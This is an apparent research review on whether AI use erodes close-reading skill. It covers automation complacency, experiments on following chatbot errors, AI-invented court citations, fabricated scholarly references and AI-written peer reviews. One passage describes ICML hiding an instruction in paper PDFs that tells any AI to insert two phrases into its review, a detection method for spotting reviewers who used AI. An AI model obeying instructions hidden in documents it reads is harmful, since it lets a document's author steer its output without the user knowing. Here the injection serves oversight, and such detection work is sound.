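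As in the other experiments, people who delegated most of the work had the lowest scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares these studies, notes that the engineers chose how to use the AI. So did the people in Liu and colleagues' and Contractor and Reyes's experiments. A pattern found in three experiments is less likely to be a coincidence, but the lower scores could still reflect differences between the people who chose to delegate and those who didn't. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to assign some people to ask for explanations and others to ask for answers.

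The engineers also knew how to program already, and were beginners only with the one library that Shen and Tamkin tested them on. Learning a library is closer to learning one area of law than to learning how to read cases.

Research on trainee doctors has a similar gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials and finds that trainees detect more adenomas while the AI is on. None of those trials tested the trainees again without AI, so the trials can't show whether the AI taught them to look more carefully or did some of the looking for them. The Norwegian study did include such a test, but even its less experienced doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

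### How much of this applies to reading

The studies differ in the features that matter most for detecting a loss of reading skill:

| Study | Time with AI before the unaided test | Group without AI | Unaided test used new material | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Minutes | Yes | Yes | Short reading passages |
| Contractor and Reyes | One session, with a test a week later | Yes | No, the same topic | Learning a topic and writing about it |
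| Shen and Tamkin | One session | Yes | No, the same library | Programming |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Up to about three years, with AI use inferred | No, but compared two kinds of problem | Yes | Mathematics, including word problems |
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months | No | Yes | Examining patients |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Several months or more | No | Yes | Examining patients |

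None of these studies followed experienced readers through months of delegation. Liu and colleagues studied the work most similar to close reading, but their experiment lasted only 15 minutes. The studies that lasted months or years are useful mainly for working out what might happen to readers and how to test it.

The short-term drop in effort is the finding most likely to apply to close reading, because Liu and colleagues observed it in people who were reading. The drop may be larger with long texts, since someone who has just received an instant answer about one judgment may find the next forty pages much less appealing than an SAT passage. But professionals have more reason to finish, and the experiment doesn't show which influence would be stronger.

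Colonoscopy resembles close reading in that a doctor has to notice something unusual in a long stretch of normal tissue, much as a lawyer has to notice an exception in pages of ordinary clauses. People who miss it often get no immediate sign of their mistake, and could become less careful without realising it. Their own impressions of their ability may not reveal the change either. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI access raised students' scores on the first test but made no difference to how much they thought they knew.

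There is also reason to think that reading would hold up better, because an AI's answer is itself a text. AI can replace a reader's source entirely, whereas a doctor whose AI highlights a spot on the screen still has to look at the bowel. Even so, people who delegate their reading may still read a great deal every day, so they are unlikely to lose basic comprehension in the way the accountants lost routine procedures.

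The habits that distinguish experts, such as asking who wrote a document or inventing cases to test a rule, are more vulnerable because reading a clear summary gives little practice in them. A reader could lose these habits and still score well on an SAT passage. Researchers studying deskilling would therefore need to test the habits themselves, for example by asking experienced lawyers to think aloud about unfamiliar judgments before and after a period of delegating their reading to AI.

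Researchers would also need to test people more than once after taking the AI away. If lawyers read less carefully on the first day without AI but recover within a few weeks, their habits have changed, and practice can restore them. If they still miss exceptions months later, even when trying to find them, they have probably lost some skill. The Polish and Norwegian studies disagree partly because they measured performance at different points, and a single test of readers would leave the same doubt about whether a decline lasts.

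## Why people stop checking AI against the source

A lawyer who can still read a judgment well may stop opening judgments because the AI's summaries are nearly always right. If a summary leaves out an exception, nobody notices, and the result for the client can be the same as if the lawyer had lost the skill. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before chatbots existed.

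### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and similar systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She pointed out that people are bad at this. Even highly motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Operators also get little practice at the work, yet have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. And if the machine decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

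Someone who asks an AI to summarise fifty articles because they don't have time to read them won't have time to check the summaries thoroughly either. They can only judge whether each summary seems plausible, and a summary that leaves out an exception usually still seems plausible.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how well people monitor automation. Participants, who were not pilots, used a simplified flight simulation in which they had to keep a drifting target centred, manage fuel levels and watch engine gauges. An automated system dealt with most engine faults, and participants had to respond to the ones it missed. For some participants, the system handled a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

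People whose system varied in reliability caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those whose system had constant reliability caught only 33%. Reliability averaged about 72% in both conditions, so the difference came from how steady the system was. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults the system missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

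This reduced monitoring is called automation complacency. A related term, automation bias, means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, which researchers call a commission error. They also study omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system didn't point it out. A tenant makes a commission error by trusting a summary that misstates the notice period, even though the lease is open on the desk. If the summary leaves out the rule on unpaid rent and the tenant never learns about it, that is an omission error.

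The 1993 experiments differ from reading in two ways. Even the better system missed one fault in eight, so participants had frequent reminders that it was fallible. They could also check a gauge at a glance, whereas checking a summary properly means reading the source. Both differences suggest that readers would check less than the participants did, but a flight simulation can't provide a detection rate for legal summaries.

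### Why practice and instructions help only partly

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains both problems in terms of attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever seems to work without them, which explains why participants in 1993 monitored well when they had no other tasks. Each time people skip a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one seems safer.

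People can also look at the source without paying enough attention to catch an error. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss cases in which people followed the automation even with contradictory information in front of them. Similarly, a reader could open a court judgment, skim it for the sentence the AI described, find something similar enough and close the document. If checking were measured by which documents someone opened, this would count as a check.

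Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice with a reliable system may even increase complacency, because it mostly teaches people that the system works.

Linda Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), compared people working alone with two-person crews and trained some of them about automation bias. The training reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag), and crews did no better than individuals. The lack of improvement on omission errors is discouraging for people who read AI summaries, since a missing exception is the hardest error to find in a summary.

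People seem to learn more from seeing the automation fail. In a 24-person experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008), participants who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A law firm could similarly slip flawed summaries into its trainees' work and then show them the errors they missed.

In another study by Skitka and colleagues, people relied less on automation when they were held accountable for their accuracy (cited in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*). But lawyers are already accountable for what they file, and the court cases below show that some still don't check.

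### How a better tool can let more errors through

Suppose a share *e* of an AI's summaries contain an error, and a reader catches a share *d* of those. The share of all summaries with an error that gets past the reader is then *e*(1 − *d*). If a better tool makes the reader less careful, *e* and *d* both fall, and the result depends on which falls further. The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

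| Summaries with an error (*e*) | Errors the reader catches (*d*) | Summaries whose error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 80% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 33% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 1.0% |

If an AI tool makes errors in 10% of its summaries and a careful reader catches four fifths of them, 2% of all summaries contain an error that the reader misses. If the tool's error rate falls to 3% and the reader stays just as careful, that share drops to 0.6%. But if the reader now catches only a fifth of the errors, it rises to 2.4%, which is more than with the worse tool.

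The better tool still lowers total error as long as the reader catches more than a third of its mistakes. If a tool's error rate is below 2%, it leaves fewer errors than the original tool and reader did together, even if the reader never checks anything. Complacency can therefore cancel out only a limited improvement in accuracy.

Checking also becomes less rewarding as the tool improves. If checking a summary against its source takes 20 minutes, a reader who checks every summary and misses nothing will find an error about every 3 hours and 20 minutes when 10% of summaries contain one, and about every 11 hours when 3% do. It is not surprising if people stop, and they may be right to, depending on how much harm an uncaught error would do. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the research on complacency in 2000, arguing that someone who rarely checks a very reliable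 system may be dividing their attention sensibly, even though they will miss some failures. Researchers need to work out how often people ought to check before calling them complacent.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, though a wrong date in a news summary usually matters less than a missing exception in a lease. It also treats *d* as depending only on the reader, when it depends on the errors too. If better models stop inventing cases but still leave out exceptions, readers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors even if they are just as careful as before.

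### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Unlike automated gauges, chatbots give reasons, and good reasons might help people spot mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond to a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, they used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

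In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven such puzzles in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

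The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people already tend to give. People without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who "followed" it would probably have made the same mistake alone. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect was probably larger when they did.

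People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it. Chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In Shaw and Nave's three experiments combined, people followed the chatbot on 73.2% of the puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong. They rejected its answer and answered correctly on 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly on 7.1%. The pooled rate of following the chatbot is lower than the 79.8% in the first experiment partly because it includes people whom the researchers had given reasons to be careful.

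The people rewarded in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious.

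Offices would find it hard to copy this result. The experiment gave people rewards and feedback together, so we can't tell which of them worked, and readers of summaries don't get instant feedback. Someone who misunderstands a contract because of a bad summary may not find out for years, if ever. The incentives also improved people's reasoning in general. Of the people who received them, 64.2% correctly solved a puzzle they had to do without the chatbot, compared with 42.4% of the others.

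Time pressure made people less likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answer and find the right one. With 30 seconds per puzzle, they did so only 6.2% of the time. People were more likely to follow the AI's mistakes if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender and describe it as broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether. Their data don't establish that difference, because they counted surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. That could include people who had thought hard about the puzzle and been persuaded by the chatbot's explanation.

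### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the correct conclusion is that there isn't enough information to answer a question. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit this. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animation, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants had access to an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

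The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one:

| How people received the AI's answer | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| On request (repeat experiment) | No | 44% | 3% |
| On request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
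| On request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| On request, no confidence ratings | No | 32% | 2% |
| On request, with reminders of the money | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. The AI therefore replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own, as well as supplying answers they didn't have. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and no money at stake rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without AI.

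Money made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment with reminders, they asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't. They also got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. But they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI, and the stakes were at most 60 cents.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to ordinary searching, where AI summaries often appear without anyone asking for them. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people almost never declined it unless money was at stake.

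The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment did not know that the AI was nearly always wrong. Most had presumably found chatbots fairly reliable on factual questions, and nobody showed them the correct answers during the experiment. Trusting an AI about a film you barely remember is reasonable in general, even though it was a mistake here. Marcoccia and colleagues say that people's behaviour can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was wrong so often. They acknowledge, however, that they don't know whether people would be equally unwilling to decline if the AI were usually right. Other AI models they tried often answered most of the questions correctly.

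If the effect extends to reading, it could matter a great deal, because close readers often have to conclude that a text leaves a question open. The lease from the first section does not settle whether disputed rent counts as "unpaid". A tenant who reads it without AI may realise this and ask a lawyer, but one who gets a confident answer from an AI may see no reason to ask.

Neither set of experiments directly tested whether people check AI against a source text. Shaw and Nave used reasoning puzzles, and Marcoccia and colleagues used film trivia. Participants had no long text to read and no source to check the AI's answer against. A reader with the court judgment at hand might check more often, because the answer is in the text, or less often, because finding it takes an hour.

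Shaw and Nave also write that deferring to AI is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the AI is more accurate than the person. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) gives the same view but limits it to well-defined tasks. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the key issue is calibration, which means knowing when the AI is helping you think and when it is thinking for you. For people who want to protect their own skills, he recommended forming an answer first and then using AI to challenge it. In the first experiment, consulting the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time made people slightly more accurate on average.

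### Court filings that nobody checked

Courts provide evidence from real work, because judges and opposing lawyers can look up every authority that a lawyer cites. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about filings that relied on material invented by AI. Its best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing at least six judicial decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers produced what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after this warning.

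The lawyers could have discovered the problem by searching for the cases in a legal database. The same brief also misrepresented some authorities, which a search alone would not reveal. Folsom, in *Bogus AI Generated Case Citations*, quotes a more recent example, a May 2026 sanctions order by Judge Stacey Neumann. Neumann read the sources cited in a lawyer's filing and in the notice that was supposed to correct it. Several did not support the claims the lawyer cited them for, and she could not find some of the quoted language in the sources.

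Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's internal group on AI. Over 200 people at the firm had received training, and it had a policy on using AI. His filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. After learning this, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. His example shows that a person can know about the risk and still not read the cases, but it can't show that training is useless, since nobody hears about the errors training prevents.

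Lawyers can make this mistake without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an invented precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post.

Judges' offices have made similar errors. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted in October 2025 that their staff had used AI to help prepare faulty orders. An intern in Neals's office used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting order contained quotations that did not exist. One of Wingate's law clerks used Perplexity as a drafting assistant, and the order referred to parties and allegations that had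 nothing to do with the case.

Both judges withdrew the documents after litigants pointed out the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports the judges as saying that neither decision had gone through their offices' usual review, and that they had since changed their procedures. Because the drafts seem to have skipped review entirely, which is an organisational failure, these incidents are poor examples of a reviewer growing inattentive.

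The litigants caught these errors because they had a strong interest in reading the orders closely. Courts depend on that interest, but it is not always enough. According to an article that Currier quotes on an ethics blog, courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot and report fake citations in their opponents' filings. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified the lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees because both had filed briefs with AI-generated mistakes, according to an ABA Journal report that Currier quotes in a separate post.

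### What the count of cases measures

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The total was about 712 eleven months earlier, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that about 90% of those decisions dated from 2025.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, *e* in the formula above has fallen, and the decline doesn't show whether lawyers check more.

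Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which would leave about 940 cases from before 2026. The database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so he must have added more than 200 older cases since then. The figures for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

If the court was right about what happened, someone in each of these cases filed a document without confirming that its authorities existed or said what the document claimed. But the total doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. If that number tripled while the number of cases doubled, the share of those filings with invented material would have fallen by a third.

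The number of undetected cases is also unknown. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that the known cases are a tiny fraction of US litigation, and argues that the danger of invented law comes from the cases courts fail to detect. Invented cases are easier to catch than misdescribed ones, so the database probably misses more of the errors that only close reading would reveal.

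People who study the same kind of data disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) writes that he had expected better technology to solve the problem by now, but that it remains significant. His collection includes suspected and disputed incidents, and he warns that an entry does not prove anyone used AI.

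Many of the people in these collections are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American cases in Charlotin's database by October 2026, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. In Lee's British collection, 64% of entries involve people representing themselves, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. These proportions don't show that lawyers are more careful, because neither source reports how many filings each group made with AI.

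Totals of court filings with AI errors are a poor guide to deskilling. Most people who represent themselves never learned to read case law, so they had no such skill to lose. Lawyers presumably did learn, but when a lawyer didn't open a case, the error is no evidence of how well they would have read it. In *Mata*, a quick search would have shown that the cited cases didn't exist. Errors in describing real cases are harder to interpret, because the lawyer may have skipped the case or read it and misunderstood it, and a sanctions order doesn't always establish which.

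## How scholars' reading is changing

Most readers of a scholarly paper take its account of earlier work on trust, so mistakes about that work tend to survive until someone reads the original. When a court filing cites an invented case, the other side gains by exposing it, but a scholarly paper usually has no such opponent.

Scholars read texts first-hand to check that a cited work supports their claim, to find the conditions that a summary leaves out, and to review papers before publication. AI is changing how they do all three, but no study has measured a decline in scholars' ability to read. Researchers have instead counted overstated summaries, invented references and AI-written reviews, all of which could become more common even if scholars' skill stayed the same.

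### Summaries that broaden a finding

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts, 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full clinical articles. They tested ten models, the newest from early 2025. They checked whether the summaries generalized from the people studied to a whole category of people, reported results in the present tense rather than the past, or made recommendations rather than reporting findings.

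For example, one text concluded that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a claim that the drug was safe.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did, depending on whether the researchers simply asked for a summary or also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

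| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones.

Human experts did much better. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the 100 clinical articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, written by specialists for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad claim. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the specialists' summaries. University press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might not have done as well as the specialists.

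These rates overstate how often a summary would mislead someone. The researchers counted even a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim, and they did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. A specialist may also supply the missing limits from memory, though a newcomer to the field can't.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the test on newer models in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, but they measured certainty rather than breadth. They had five models, most of them small, paraphrase 397 scientific findings or rewrite them as newspaper reports. Another AI model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases and 44% to 75% of the newspaper versions. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

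Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reporting findings in the media inflated about 30% of them. A model that changes the certainty of 60% of findings, and raises it 1.5 to 2 times as often as it lowers it, inflates 36% to 40% of them. That is somewhat worse than the rate for people, but the two figures come from different texts and methods. Certainty is also hard to judge, and the people who checked a sample of the AI's judgments often disagreed with one another.

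Some of the overstatement comes from the scientists themselves. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an AI model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the abstract tended to make a stronger claim than the discussion section. A scholar who reads only abstracts therefore gets an inflated account even without using a chatbot, and an AI with access only to the abstract works from the same account.

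Scholars can't read everything, so they often use a summary of a source they wouldn't have read anyway. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, call this the strongest objection to their own worries about AI summaries. They express the value of a summary of length *L* as *V*(*L*) = *R*(*L*) × *U*(*L*) ÷ *C*(*L*), where *R* is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, *U* is whether anyone can safely act on the summary, and *C* is the attention it requires. Shortening a summary reduces *C* and raises its value until it is too short to state the conditions under which the finding holds, at which point *U* falls sharply.

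The formula is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities, but it shows that the right length for a summary depends on the reader's purpose. A scholar deciding whether to read a paper may need only the direction of its result, while someone writing a clinical guideline needs to know the dose, the patients and the duration. Spitale and Germani's main fear is that a scholar will save a summary made for deciding what to read and later use it to write a guideline. They acknowledge that nobody has tracked how often this happens.

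### References that don't exist

In early 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited a work under his name that he did not recognise, Naddaf and Quill report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*. The work's title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Anyone who had tried to open the cited work would have discovered the problem.

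Invented references are becoming more common in several fields. Maxim Topaz and colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 invented references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained any in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In the proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

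Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a much higher estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They tried to match the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team subtracted the failure rate from before chatbots. By August 2025, the remainder had reached 0.27% of references in the journal articles and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science, law and the humanities. The team projected 146,932 invented references for 2025. The share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 percentage points or more in all four collections.

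The two estimates for biomedical journals differ so much partly because the teams counted different things. Topaz's team counted individual references it had identified as fabricated. According to a comment on the Retraction Watch article, it also left out almost a quarter of references because they had no working identifier, and invented references may be especially common among those. Zhao and colleagues' method would miss fewer invented references, but it would also count any other increase since 2022 in hard-to-find sources. There is much stronger evidence that invented references are increasing than there is for any particular estimate of how common they are.

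Peer review removes only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. In 2026 the organisers of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after a final check found references to non-existent work. Reviewers had caught many others earlier.

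Invented references existed before chatbots. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had a reference that was untraceable or had seriously wrong details. In 2025, the rate rose to 1.61%. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, and the team suspects it came from a website's "cite" button.

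### Citing work unread

The best-known estimate of how many scholars cited work unread before AI is based on copied mistakes of this kind. In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury studied how misprints spread from one reference list to another, and estimated that only about a fifth of people who cite a paper have read it. Their method assumes that people who copy a reference haven't read the work, but a scholar can read a paper carefully and still copy its details from elsewhere. In the *GhostCite* survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they pasted in references without checking them, and 17% of those who used AI said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The 17% figure is probably too low, since few people like to admit citing papers they haven't read.

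An invented reference is also weaker evidence of unread work than it appears. A detection company found invented references in papers accepted for NeurIPS, another large AI conference. The organisers suggested to Fortune (2026) that authors may have given an AI a partial description of a source and asked it to format the reference. Authors who did this could have read the real paper. One example in *Testing Our Foundations* has a real title and the correct venue but entirely the wrong authors, which fits this explanation.

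As in court filings, citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than citing an invented one. Human authors have long made this mistake. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled dozens of studies of medical journals and estimated in 2025 that about 17% of statements citing a source misrepresented it, roughly half of them seriously. Their 2015 review put the total at about 25%.

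The errors can also accumulate. Spitale and Germani describe a 2009 study by Steven Greenberg that traced the citations around one biomedical claim. Authors had made hypotheses look like established facts simply by citing them, and eight of nine funded grant applications contained such distortions.

AI research agents, which search for papers and write a report with citations, make the same mistake more often. In a test of 14 models, cited by Spitale and Germani, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to something relevant, but the source supported the sentence citing it only 39% to 77% of the time. The best models may therefore be close to the older human figure, while the worst are far behind it. The comparison is loose, since the two sets of researchers used different standards and subjects. The rate of support fell by about 42% as the agents went from two searches to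 150, perhaps because they had more material to misdescribe.

### Peer reviews written by AI

A reviewer may be the only person outside a research team who reads its paper closely before publication. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of the reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram benefits from finding AI text. ICLR (2026) gives no percentage in its own account. The organisers ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told the senior reviewers which ones both detectors had classified as entirely AI-written, but treated that classification as only one sign of possible low quality.

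Another conference, ICML, used a method that makes false accusations much less likely. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use the same pair by chance. The method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use AI at all.

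Those 795 reviews were about 1% of the conference's total, but this is a minimum. The organisers didn't count reviewers who had permission to use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, and others could escape detection by rewording the AI's text. The rate of rule-breaking among people who had promised not to use AI must have been above 1%, since they wrote only some of the reviews.

The watermark shows that an AI processed a paper, but not how much of it the reviewer read. A reviewer might read the paper carefully, form an opinion and let the AI write it up, or might skim the abstract and write every word themselves. Agarwal and colleagues say that they are not judging the quality of the reviews.

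Human peer reviewers miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ, who found about three errors per paper on average. An AI might well find more, and a conference that cared only about catching errors could reasonably use one. But if reviewers stop reading, a paper may be published before anyone independent of its authors has tried to understand it.

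### The dispute in the humanities

Scientists usually want a summary to be accurate, but many literary scholars object to delegating reading even when the summary is accurate, because they think part of the value of interpretation lies in doing it. Culbertson draws on the literary theorist Wolfgang Iser, who held that a text's meaning comes from what readers do with it. Someone reading *A Tale of Two Cities* forms a view of Alexandre Manette, a prisoner released after eighteen years, uses it to guess how his life will turn out, and revises it as the novel goes on. Someone who is given a finished interpretation skips this process, even if the interpretation is good.

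*Interpretation; or, AI's Missing Algorithm*, an essay in *Australian Literary Studies*, defends literary study as slow, deliberative work in universities that increasingly reward fast output. Drawing on the media theorist Florian Cramer, it also argues that computer analysis involves interpretation at every stage, starting with the choice of what to record, but that analysts treat that interpretation as a fault to remove. On this view, an AI's reading of an archive contains judgements that nobody has openly made or defended.

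Scholars on the other side point to the texts that close reading leaves out. In *Conjectures on World Literature* (2000), Franco Moretti argued that critics were generalising about literature from a tiny canon, and that reading more couldn't fix this because there are too many books. He proposed "distant reading", which means studying patterns across many texts without reading each one. Language models extend this approach to handwritten archives and to languages the scholar doesn't know.

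AI can also help with texts that specialists struggle to read. In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (2022), Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues asked historians to fill gaps in damaged Greek inscriptions. The historians were right 25% of the time alone and 72% of the time with an AI called Ithaca, which scored 62% by itself. The historians evidently improved on the AI's suggestions, but the researchers didn't test whether they were better or worse without it afterwards.

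The two sides are often making different kinds of claim:

| Claim | Kind of claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars who let AI interpret for them become worse interpreters | Skill | Unaided tests over several years |
| Working out an interpretation is worthwhile even if an AI's is just as good | Value | Argument about what scholarship is for |
| AI lets scholars study texts they could not read alone | What the AI can do | Comparing its readings with those of specialists |
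| Knowing a little about many texts is better than knowing a few well | Value | Argument, and the question a scholar is asking |

Some arguments mix the two. Iser wrote that reading is a pleasure only when it is active and creative. This is partly a prediction about readers, and it fits the poetry experiment, in which copying the AI's interpretation was associated with lower enjoyment.

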